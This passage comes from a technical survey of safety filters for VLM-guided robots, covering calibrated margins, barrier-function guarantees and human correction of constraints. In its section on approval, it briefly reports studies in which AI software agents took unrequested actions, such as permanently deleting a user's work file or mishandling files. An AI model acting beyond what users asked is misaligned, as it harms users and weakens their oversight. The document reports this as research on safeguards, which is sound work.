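A larger margin may send the cup around the other side of the laptop, where the camera sees the back of the screen and the mapping error is different. The margin then no longer fits the images the robot collects along its new route. Dixit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating for the worst position in each room, which makes their margin much larger. Their method assumes that the obstacles don't move.

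People can also react to the margin, for example by stepping closer when an arm keeps farther away. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this problem for robots among other moving agents. Its aim is to find a margin that remains valid after those agents adapt to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) presents a method that updates the robot's controller in rounds and uses prediction regions that allow for the resulting change in behaviour. With real people, each round would require new data, and a robot that changes too much between rounds would need very large regions.

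### Rare hazards behind a good average

If 4% of the hazards a robot meets involve knives, the system could miss every one of them, along with 1% of the other hazards, and still meet a 5% limit on missed hazards. A team can prevent this by calibrating each type of hazard separately, but each type then needs its own data. A 1% limit for knives requires at least 99 calibration scenes with knives, and many more if the team wants to be confident that its particular set wasn't too easy.

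Separate margins can also keep the filter usable. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests a robot that has to keep another robot in its camera's view. Position errors grow near the edge of the image, so a single margin calibrated on low-risk positions was too small there and led to violations. A single margin calibrated on high-risk positions was too large elsewhere and often left the quadratic program without a solution. Separate margins for different levels of risk, with a smooth transition between them, avoided both problems. A filter for household objects could use a larger margin for glass, which depth cameras measure poorly, than for books.

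The robot has to identify an object correctly to apply the right margin or threshold. If the model mistakes a knife for a spoon, the program will use the threshold for spoons, however carefully the team calibrated the one for knives. Keeping every plausible object type and applying the most cautious of their thresholds is safer, though it adds more false constraints.

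## Working out what guarantee remains when perception can be wrong

A calibrated margin limits how often a forbidden region is in the wrong place, and the filter's proof shows that the robot stays out of the regions the filter receives. A claim about the whole system has to combine the two. The result is a conditional guarantee, a proof of safety that holds only under certain assumptions.

### The guarantee and its proof

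Let C be the set of states that are truly safe. The filter doesn't know C. It has a function ĥ, built from the VLM's answers and the map, and it treats the set Ĉ where ĥ ≥ 0 as safe. The robot never leaves C if four assumptions hold throughout the task:

1. Containment: every state in Ĉ is also in C.
2. Start: the robot is inside Ĉ when the filter begins to enforce ĥ.
3. Model: the robot moves as the dynamics model predicts.
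4. Feasibility: some allowed command always satisfies the constraints, and the filter's output doesn't jump between nearby states.

The proof is short. The filter passes only commands for which dĥ/dt ≥ −αĥ. Therefore

d/dt (e^(αt) ĥ) = e^(αt) (dĥ/dt + αĥ) ≥ 0

so e^(αt)ĥ never falls, and ĥ at time t is at least ĥ(0)e^(−αt). The start assumption makes ĥ(0) zero or more, so the robot stays in Ĉ, and containment then places it in C.

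### Testing the assumptions against a fallible model

Kim (2026) warns in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many published guarantees assume their barrier function is valid without proving it. A function drawn around an obstacle is only a candidate barrier until someone shows that, at every state in the safe set, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. This is easy to show for an arm that follows velocity commands, as long as the regions stay still. A zero-velocity command keeps ĥ constant, which satisfies the condition wherever ĥ ≥ 0, however many regions the VLM adds. A robot with inertia can't always stop in time, and each false constraint adds a condition that its commands must meet. If no command meets them all, the filter's output is undefined and the proof no longer applies.

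The dynamics model is never exact, but small errors have a limited effect. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed robot stays in a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. For example, if disturbances can make ĥ fall 0.02 m/s faster than the model predicts and α is 2 per second, the robot goes at most 0.02/2 = 0.01 m over the boundary, which a physical margin can absorb. In hardware tests described in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value briefly became negative, and the margin prevented a collision while the filter recovered.

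Larger departures can void the proof. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone that responds to velocity commands after a 0.24-second delay, and states that its filter has no safety guarantee because the implementation departs from the proof in four ways. Scene understanding also affects this assumption when the robot carries something because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, a new load can invalidate the robot's earlier estimate of how it can stop.

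Of the assumptions, containment depends most on the VLM. It requires that every hazard have a constraint, that each constraint be attached to the right object with the right relation, and that the constrained region cover the whole danger. Tsai and colleagues define protection validity as whether the active constraints still express the safety requirement, and protection viability as whether the robot still has a way to satisfy them. Correcting an invalid constraint can reveal that no safe response is left, so an error in containment can lead to a failure of the start or feasibility assumption.

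### What an error bound buys

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, dealt with a robot that estimates its state from camera images. They assume that the estimate x̂ lies within a distance ε of the true state and require every command to satisfy

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

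L₁, L₂ and L₃ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast ∇h·f, αh and ∇h·g can change as the state changes. If the ordinary condition holds at the estimate with this margin, it also holds at the true state. When ε = 0, the constraint reduces to the ordinary condition. Because the constraint includes the size of the command, ‖u‖, the problem is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still convex and a standard solver can handle it.

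For the cup, the state is its position relative to the laptop, so an error in the laptop's mapped position is an error in the state. L₁ is zero because the cup moves only when commanded. With the distance barrier and α = 2 per second, L₂ is 2 per second. L₃ is 5 per metre because a sideways error of 1 cm, at 0.20 m from the laptop's centre, turns the direction of ∇h by about 0.05 radians.

Suppose ε is 3.5 cm and the cup appears to be 0.30 m from the centre. The cup may then approach at up to 0.11 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s if the map were exact. The filter also limits sideways motion to 0.74 m/s, whereas the ordinary condition doesn't limit it. The direction to the laptop is uncertain, so the filter treats any fast motion as partly an approach.

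Simply enlarging the forbidden region by 3.5 cm would allow an approach at 0.13 m/s, and this enlargement is enough if the error stays constant while the arm moves. The measurement-robust condition also covers an error that varies during the motion, as long as it never exceeds ε.

Dean and colleagues also use the condition in reverse to calculate how much error the filter can tolerate. In the cup example, their formula gives a tolerance of 10 cm over the whole safe set. With a larger error, there may be states where no command is certain to lead away from the laptop. The perception system's developers can use this tolerance as a target, and the paper shows that they should collect training images most densely where the tolerance is smallest.

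The experiments used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. When the researchers shifted the measured angle by 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust filter kept it inside. The outcome was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the angle. The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, so in practice the method tolerated slightly more than the assumed bound of 0.2.

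The guarantee depends on knowing ε, and later work tries to relax this requirement. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs a robust barrier function without needing to know the size of the error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses measurements unlike the training data, for which an error bound fixed in advance may be wrong.

### A misplaced laptop and a missed one

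If the mapped centre of the laptop is within 3.5 cm of the true centre, a circle of radius 0.235 m around the mapped centre contains the whole 0.20 m circle around the true one. If the VLM never reports the laptop, there is no mapped centre, so the filter has no function to apply ε to. The filter might enforce a region around a book half a metre away, but widening that region by 3.5 cm leaves the laptop as exposed as before. The margin would have to grow until the known regions happened to cover the laptop, which would put most of the table off limits to the robot.

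The probability of missing a hazard has to be estimated separately. Ravichandran and colleagues estimate how likely their VLM is to detect an unsafe region, based on where the region lies relative to the robot. If that probability were 80% for each look and the looks were independent, the VLM would miss the region in all three of three looks 0.8% of the time. But the looks are probably not independent, because a region that is hard to recognise in one look tends to be hard to recognise in the next. The researchers therefore reserve one third of the permitted risk for contexts in which the VLM can't make safe detections at all, and use a cautious detection probability for other contexts.

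The robot's speed determines how many answers the VLM can give before the robot leaves the area assumed to be safe. The calculation assumes that the first 4 m around the robot are safe. At 4.1 seconds per answer, the VLM gives three answers before a robot moving at 0.30 m/s has covered that distance, and six if the robot moves at 0.15 m/s.

The resulting certificate guarantees that the robot will avoid undetected unsafe regions on at least 90% of its trajectories if the estimated detection probabilities are right. In simulation, CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks. This is consistent with the certificate but doesn't confirm it, since a true failure rate of almost 20% could also produce two failures in 30.

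### Adding up the risks

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a system misses a hazard in 2% of tasks and a position error exceeds its margin in 5%. At least one of these errors then occurs in at most 7% of tasks. If nothing else can put part of the filter's set outside the truly safe one, the filter's set lies inside it in at least 93% of tasks. The robot is safe in those tasks if the other three assumptions hold.

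The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. If they were, the combined rate would be 6.9%, and if every missed hazard fell in a task that also had a position error, it would be 5%. Other errors, such as a wrong spatial relation, add their own terms to the bound. Both rates must be per task rather than per image. The team's uncertainty about the rates also adds up, so if the team is 99% sure of each limit, it can be at least 98% sure of the total.

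Not every such error leads to an accident, but a guarantee that may not hold in up to 7% of tasks is still weak for daily use. For a robot that carries out 20 tasks a day, it would not hold in up to 1.4 of them on average.

The bound on the chance of at least one failure is the sum of the individual error rates, so it grows quickly with the number of objects. If a team calibrates the position margins of five objects separately at 5% each, the bound is 25%. Even if the failures were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. The same problem arises over time. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) predicts the positions of moving obstacles for N future steps and notes that covering all of them at error rate α requires calibrating each step at α/N, which produces larger regions. With the same correction, keeping the overall bound for five objects at 5% requires calibrating each at 1%.

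The alternative is to calibrate on the worst error in each scene. For every held-out scene, the team records only the largest of the five position errors, then sets the margin from those values at a 5% failure rate. All five objects then lie within the margin in 95% of new scenes, however their errors are related. This margin is almost the same as with separate calibration at 1% per object if the five errors are independent, but it can be much smaller if a poor camera position tends to shift all five objects together. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) applies a combined score to predictions over time, and its regions shrank most in the case study where large errors were more common.

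*Predictive Semantic Safety* divides each error by a typical error for that object and prediction time before taking the maximum, so the worst-measured object doesn't determine the distance for all the others, as it would with a single margin. If the typical errors are 2 cm for a glass and 0.5 cm for a book, multiplying them by a calibrated factor of 2 gives margins of 4 cm and 1 cm.

In that system's simulations with a four-legged robot, 99.3% of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. But the guarantee covers only objects on a list drawn up independently of the VLM's predictions. Detecting hazards missing from that list is outside the paper's stated scope, so a team would still have to add the 2% for missed hazards.

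### Constraints that appear during motion

Suppose the VLM recognises the laptop only when the cup is already over the laptop's edge, 5 cm inside the new region. Then h for the laptop is −0.05 as soon as it is defined, so the start assumption fails even though the robot hasn't broken any rule it had received. Standing still is no longer a valid command, because the condition now requires h to rise.

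Ravichandran and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a filter for obstacles hidden from view that allows constraints to change abruptly. It requires the robot's actual state to lie in the new recoverable set, from which a backup manoeuvre can still avoid the obstacles. A filter could preserve its safety proof by rejecting every update that fails this test, but if the laptop is real, rejecting the update would be a mistake because the cup would stay above the keyboard.

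The ordinary condition already drives the robot back towards the safe set, as Ames and colleagues note, but the robot approaches the set exponentially and in theory never reaches it. Two papers offer stricter versions. In *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tighten the violated constraint so that the robot reaches the original boundary in finite time, and they derive conditions under which the motors can achieve this. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) presents a method that brings the robot back at a preset time, and gives an undetected unsafe region as one reason this is needed.

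A gentler option is to grow the region gradually. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses ramp functions to switch constraints on and off without a jump in the command. For the cup, the region could start with its edge at the cup's position and reach full size a second later. The table compares simple versions of these responses for the cup, with α = 2 per second.

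| Response | Minimum outward speed at first | Time until the cup is out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition | 0.10 m/s | Still 0.7 cm inside after 1 s |
| Ordinary condition aimed 2 cm beyond the edge | 0.14 m/s | 0.63 s |
| Preset return after 0.5 s at constant speed | 0.10 m/s | 0.5 s |
| Region that grows to full size over 1 s | 0.05 m/s | 1 s |

With the growing region, the proof holds throughout, but for the first second it covers a set that includes unsafe states. Gradual tightening therefore suits small increases in a margin and hazards that the VLM recognises early. The region must also grow no faster than the robot can retreat. For a cup already above a laptop, a preset return time is better, as long as the required speed doesn't cause a spill. Allowing violations with a penalty is not enough because, as Wabersich and Zeilinger point out, softened constraints don't necessarily bring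 the robot back. Their predictive filter adds constraints that tighten step by step along the planned path and end in a safe set.

None of these conditions ensures that the way out is free of other unrecognised hazards. The drone in *Aero-VPA* retraces its path at 0.3 m/s when it is within 0.45 m of a remembered obstacle, and stops if the way back is blocked. An arm could also retrace its path, since it has just passed through that space without a collision.

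Designers can avoid the jump when the VLM's output only needs to make the robot more cautious. The system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* changes α and leaves h unchanged, so a robot with h ≥ 0 remains inside its safe set after every update. The proof holds for any positive, time-varying α as long as a valid command exists, but lowering α can't exclude a place that h permits. The VLM takes 0.158 seconds on average to respond and runs outside the control loop, which repeats every 0.017 seconds. With the obstacle's geometry fixed, the robot kept 0.405 m farther from a person than from a harmless object.

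### Constraints that vanish

The filter raises no alarm when a constraint disappears, because removing a region only enlarges Ĉ. If the hazard is still there, containment fails even though h looks better than before. A constraint can disappear when the laptop leaves the camera's view or when the VLM changes its answer. Farooq and colleagues suggest that images taken at near-contact may be blurred or blocked, which could explain why their models recognised so few unsafe frames even when they had warned earlier. A filter that uses only the latest answer could therefore drop the constraint just as the robot reaches the hazard.

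Safari and Hoagg (2024), in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments*, combine the most recent safe sets from a sensor such as a laser scanner into one smooth barrier function. The combined set is roughly the union of the individual ones, so the robot can still use space that an earlier scan found to be free. This works for surfaces because each scan covers only part of the surroundings. Combining a VLM's judgments this way would be dangerous, because a state would count as safe if the VLM had judged it safe in any recent image. An old result that missed the laptop would then override a new one that detected it. Semantic constraints instead need a rule that keeps a region forbidden until there is evidence to release it.

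Tsai and colleagues propose such a memory, which would store each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to lift it. In their example, a robot wipes up paint with a cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. The robot may not use the cloth on a pale chair until it has checked that the cloth is clean, even if its task record reads "cleaned".

In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, SafeMem, in task planning. SafeMem keeps objects and their relations in a graph after they leave the camera's view, so a robot about to water a plant still has a record of the power strip beside it. In simulated household tasks seen through a single camera on the robot, planners completed 59% of tasks safely with the memory and 21% without it. Overall task completion was similar,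 at 79% with the memory and 75% without. SafeMem reduces the planner's blind spots but provides no guarantee. It can also be set to let the planner ignore some warnings to avoid deadlock.

A memory preserves false constraints too, and these accumulate unless new evidence can remove them. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) treats both the number of objects and their positions as uncertain, so objects can appear and vanish as evidence changes. In a simulation with many false detections, the filter's barrier value sometimes became negative, but the value calculated from the objects' true positions never did. This is the better kind of error for a filter, although each false drop can trigger an unnecessary recovery movement.

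### Whether conditional guarantees are worth having

Sceptics argue that a conditional proof moves all the risk into perception without reducing it. Kim's criticism supports them, especially for robot arms. If an arm can stop almost immediately, a simple rule against entering forbidden regions already prevents collisions, so a barrier function's proof adds little. CORE's results also support them, since none of its failures came from enforcement. Tsai and colleagues add that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the scene, given the evidence available at the time.

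Researchers had a similar argument about self-driving cars. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules and equations for proving that a car drives safely. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the equations also need correct measurements, and that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much.

Published work often leaves perception assumptions vague. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Safety was the most common guarantee, but only 8.5% of the assumption labels were for sensing and perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling.

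The same survey also contains a strong argument for conditional proofs. It defines an assumption as a statement that could turn out to be false and that connects a proof about a model to a fact about a real system. A team that writes its assumptions down can test them. After a near miss, the team can then look for the assumptions that failed, where without a proof it would have to consider the VLM, the map, the controller and the motors.

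A proof can also show which perception errors matter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test that compares the actions a safety rule permits under the car's picture of its surroundings with those it permits under a correct one. In the cup example, an ordinary accuracy score would be the same for two mapping errors of equal size, even if one only delays the robot by enlarging the forbidden region and the other is dangerous because it uncovers part of the laptop.

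Kim recommends stating the safe set and the conditions under which the safety claim applies, and checking that a valid command exists under the robot's real limits. Kim doesn't recommend replacing proofs with trials, because a system that succeeds a million times can still fail on the next run.

For semantic filters, conditional guarantees are easiest to justify when a team can measure the assumption directly, as with position errors. They are harder to justify for missed hazards, because a measured miss rate covers only the hazards that the test's labellers thought of. Even when the assumption can be measured, the measurements describe average behaviour rather than the worst case, as *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges of its own conformal guarantees.

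An honest safety claim for the cup-carrying arm would therefore state its limits: "In at least 93% of tasks in kitchens like those we tested, the constraints cover every hazard on this list, and the arm then obeys them if it starts outside the forbidden regions and its motors respond as modelled." A buyer can check each part of this claim, unlike a claim that the arm is "provably safe".

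## Letting people confirm and correct the constraints

Someone in the room may notice that a laptop has no constraint because the VLM never reported it, an omission that a calibrated margin can't fix. People can approve or edit the list of constraints before a task. They can also answer a question when the model is unsure, as KnowNo's users do when several options remain plausible, and correct the robot as it moves, for example by saying "don't go near the rug".

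People who review constraints before a task have time to think, but they have to foresee the hazards. The system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* helps by prompting the user to create a new hazard template when a dangerous command matches none in its library. Correcting a moving robot takes less foresight, but the robot may already be close to the hazard, so the filter has to change quickly.

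### From a spoken remark to a new safe set

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built such a system for a wheeled robot. The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture and a reachability filter computed from that map. When a person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the system works in four steps:

1. OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, takes the current camera image and everything the person has said so far, and draws boxes around the matching parts of the image.
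2. The program uses depth data to project the boxes onto the floor. It ignores pixels beyond a set distance, because they may show free space behind the hazard.
3. It adds the resulting area to the forbidden set.
4. It recomputes V, the largest safety margin the robot can maintain from each state, and the filter uses the new V.

The last step, computing V, is the slowest. The standard method starts with V equal to the distance from the forbidden set and updates it until it stops changing. Santos and colleagues instead start from the previous V, which is called warm-starting. Adding a rug to the map changes V mainly near the rug, so most of the old values are already correct.

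*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that warm-starting reaches the exact answer when the forbidden set grows. The old V is then too high in some places but never too low, and the updates lower it to the correct values. Until they finish, the filter underestimates the danger. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows that each update makes V less unsafe, so the robot can still use the intermediate results. The time saved varies. In the 2019 paper's simplest example, enlarging the forbidden set took 6.0 seconds with a warm start and 6.4 without.

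Santos and colleagues tested their system in two simulated homes, where the robot had to avoid a workout area and an expensive rug. Only the robot with both the spoken constraint and the safety filter obeyed every rule. A planner that received the same regions but had no filter collided in one home and drove over the rug in the other. The filter was active 24% of the time in the first home and 62% in the second. In a test on a real robot, the filter kept the robot out of an area marked with caution tape, and it reached the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that cut through the area. These tests show that the method can work, but they cover too few scenes to give a good estimate of how often it fails.

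In one home, the size of the forbidden region depended on how the person worded the remark. When the person said "floormat and weights", the region was 0.83 times the area of the true one. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. In the other home, where the remark was about a rug, every wording gave roughly the right area.

The researchers also varied when the person spoke. The update took about 3 seconds, and the robot avoided the workout area if the remark came early enough for the update to finish. When the remark came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could not avoid the area entirely, and the filter steered it out as fast as possible. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the simulated robot travels 3 metres during an update. A robot that slowed down as soon as it heard a warning would often have enough time for the update.

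### Corrections since 2024

Feng and colleagues compared their system, which outlines objects more precisely, with the box method of Santos and colleagues, using the same type of filter for both. For exclusion zones, the robot obeyed the rule in 100% of runs with outlines and 70% with boxes. Oversized regions made the robot run out of time in 5% of runs with outlines and 45% with boxes. The user can also check the filled-in template.

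*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, which lets people adjust an assistive arm while it touches or moves around them. A language model turns each remark into a change of position, speed or force. The robot then says what it will change, or asks a question if the remark is unclear.

BRIDGE has to give "near" a numerical meaning. For "go faster near my elbow", it multiplies the planned speed by

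1 + (k − 1)e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance to the elbow, k is 2 by default and σ is 7 cm. The speed doubles at the elbow, rises by 61% at 7 cm and by 14% at 14 cm. The researchers chose σ in pilot tests with an arm that works close to the body. For a mobile robot and a rug, "near" might mean half a metre, so the robot should state the distance it has chosen.

Eighteen older adults used BRIDGE in three tasks and rated it as more interactive and transparent than a version that made the same changes without replying. Those ratings don't show that the replies helped participants catch mistakes. BRIDGE also changes the planned motion rather than a filter's constraints, so the correction could have no effect on a different planner.

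Some remarks express a feeling without stating a rule. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example "that scared me, it's too fast!" from a person with paralysis. A rule to slow down whenever the robot approaches might miss what the person meant. The paper's system therefore draws on knowledge from occupational therapy and produces decision trees that people can read.

Corrections often take more than one attempt. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people needed an average of 2.4 rounds to get the plan they wanted, and they noticed some incoherent changes. Repeated rounds are acceptable when the plan is only on a screen, but a moving robot can act on a misinterpreted correction before the person has finished restating it.

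A system that never asks the user questions can also hide a misunderstanding. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests an instruction to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the objects to choose from are cylinders. The learned filter still guided the arm to the cylinders of the right colours in 64% of runs. That may be what the user wanted, but the filter had no way to report that the cube was missing, whereas a system with a written constraint could ask the user about it.

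### Adding a constraint and lifting one

If a person says "don't go near the rug" and means a different rug, the robot takes an unnecessary detour. "It's fine, the cup is empty" is riskier, because the person wants a constraint lifted but doesn't name it. The robot has to infer that the remark concerns the rule about water above the laptop. The person may also be looking at another cup, or may not have noticed that this one still has some coffee in it.

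Suppose the detour around the laptop takes 10 seconds and an hour of the robot's time is worth $20. An unnecessary detour then costs about 6 cents. If a full cup would spill onto a $1,000 laptop once in 1,000 passes, wrongly lifting the constraint costs an average of $1 per pass, about 18 times as much. The shortcut is worthwhile only if the cup is at least 94% likely to be empty. If the robot were carrying hot coffee over a child, saving 10 seconds would not justify even a very small chance of error.

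| | "Don't go near the rug" | "It's fine, the cup is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cost of a mistake | A detour or an unfinished task | Liquid on the laptop |
| When the change takes effect | At once | After a check and an explicit yes |
| What the robot asks | Whether the region is right, while already avoiding it | Which cup the person means and whether anything is in it |
| How long it lasts | Until someone lifts it | Until the robot puts the cup down or someone fills it |
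| V during a warm-started update | Too optimistic, so the robot should slow down | Too cautious, which is safe |

The last row follows from Herbert and colleagues' proofs. When the forbidden set shrinks, a warm start may leave some safe states forbidden, although in practice it nearly always reached the exact answer. It can also be slower than starting from scratch, taking 9.3 seconds instead of 6.0 in their example. The delay is harmless because the robot keeps avoiding the old forbidden region until the computation finishes.

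Adding a constraint can be risky because the new region may already contain the robot, as can happen when the VLM adds constraints during motion. Even then, the program should slow the robot without waiting for the person to confirm.

Santos and colleagues' system only adds forbidden regions, so it never removes one by mistake. But it also could not shrink the forbidden set if somebody said "never mind the rug", and the detector might even mark the rug again. This is safe for a short run, but over weeks the old restrictions would fill the map. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active constraints. With a cap, a program could drop an old constraint to make room for a new one without asking anyone. BRIDGE accepts "undo that", which also needs care in a safety filter because undoing an added constraint removes it.

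Some constraints should stay in force whatever the user says. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots that plan with language models, has a rule that user approval does not override a hard safety constraint. BRIDGE applies a simple version of this to speed by capping the combined effect of repeated requests to go faster. In the cup example, a user could lift the rule about the laptop but not the minimum distance from people.

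The robot can also check what the person says. The system in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* gives its language model logged driving data along with the user's latest instruction, so that the model can correct false information between runs. For the cup, a force sensor in the wrist could check the person's claim immediately. If the robot knows the weight of the empty cup, it can detect 200 ml of water as an extra 200 g. The robot should keep the constraint when the measurement contradicts the person.

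A robot should not treat a person's silence as confirmation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) found that several unsafe actions arise when a robot assumes that a tired or uncertain patient is ready. The paper recommends blocking motion until the required confirmations are complete.

### How carefully people approve

Explicit approval is weaker evidence of what a person wants than it seems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated AI assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. When people had to approve every action, they allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of 34 people allowed the permanent deletion of a work file.

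Another group set rules in advance for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful, and nothing real was at stake, so people may be more careful with a robot holding hot coffee. But the result suggests that a general "May I?" is a poor safeguard when lifting a constraint. "Is there anything in the blue cup?" is a better question because the person has to check a fact.

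People who are asked too many questions stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

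In Yan's study, the people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that rate, reviewing all 204 object-relation combinations for the 17 objects on Brunke and colleagues' table would take about 27 minutes. A robot could instead show only the constraints the model proposes, grouped into lines such as "keep open drinks away from all electronics". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar step for software agents, where users approve a whole plan instead of each action.

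A shorter list still doesn't show which constraints the model missed. At the rates Brunke and colleagues measured, 100 real constraints would produce a list of about 165 entries, with 66 wrong entries and one real constraint missing. Someone deleting the 66 wrong entries could easily delete a real one too. The robot should therefore also show which objects have no constraint, so that a person can spot an unprotected hearing aid.

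Even then, people will overlook hazards, so they also need an easy way to interrupt the robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of software agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

### Text, coloured regions and motion previews

In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021) had 30 people, mostly students, work with no-go regions for a mobile robot. Participants saw the robot's understanding of the region as shading on a map, as a virtual fence on a phone's camera view, or by watching the robot drive around the region for about 12 seconds. Most participants (73%) liked the drive best, while 23% preferred the fence and 3% the map.

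People said they trusted the robot more after watching it drive, averaging 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 without feedback. Yet they drew larger regions around a fragile object, averaging 14,500 cm² compared with 9,300 cm². The groups were small, but the difference is a reason not to judge a display by questionnaires alone. The researchers told everyone that the robot knew where the region was, so the study didn't test whether people would notice if it was misplaced.

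A preview can show the motion without moving the robot, but it can also block the user's view. In a six-person pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a cloud of semi-transparent robot poses in virtual reality helped people see how much space the robot would use. It also hid important parts of the workspace, and the researchers left it out of the main study. *OVITA* (2025) describes a simpler display that draws the original and changed paths and explains the generated code, so users can find the model's errors before the robot moves.

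| Display | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Text: "No water above the laptop" | A wrong relation, object type or distance | A rule attached to the book beside the laptop |
| Coloured region on the camera image | A region in the wrong place, or an object without one | A rule that applies to the wrong held object |
| Preview of the motion | A path over the laptop or a pointless detour | A wrong region that this path doesn't touch |

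When the robot adds a constraint, a short sentence and a coloured region are usually enough to explain it, since the robot is already being cautious. Before removing a constraint, the robot should show the new path over the laptop and say which cup it believes is empty. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends telling users whether they could undo an action's effects, which here means warning them that a spill on the keyboard can't be undone.

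## Detecting unforeseen hazards and switching to a fallback

People can add a constraint that the model missed, but they aren't always watching and can't foresee every hazard. A VLM can also check the scene while the robot works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong, even if no constraint covers it. The robot then switches to a fallback, a prepared safe behaviour such as stopping or retreating. An alarm may not include the location of the danger, so the robot also needs a way to choose a fallback that suits the hazard.

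### Semantic anomalies

Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged because a truck ahead was carrying switched-off traffic lights, and Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the car arguably recognised the object correctly but misunderstood its situation. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole. A steaming pan on a child's play table would be a household equivalent.

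Their monitor processed two camera images per second of simulated driving. An open-vocabulary detector turned each image into a list of objects with their context, such as "traffic light on a truck". The monitor then used a language model, text-davinci-003, to identify anything on the list that could cause the car to make an error. The researchers compared the monitor with two conventional detectors. SCOD estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how different an image is from ordinary ones.

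| Monitor | Anomalies detected (of 50) | Normal observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

The scoring favours detection because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. At two checks a second, flagging 22% of normal observations means a false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average. At ordinary traffic lights the false alarm rate was 46%, partly because the object detector reported billboards that weren't there. The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80% with a similar false alarm rate, so a robot needs both kinds of monitor.

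### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

An unusual sight is often harmless. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) gives the example of a rescuer who mistakes a red costume for blood and overlooks a real hazard nearby. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) separate detecting anomalies from judging danger in a system called AESOP. A fast detector flags unusual scenes, and a slower language model decides whether they are dangerous.

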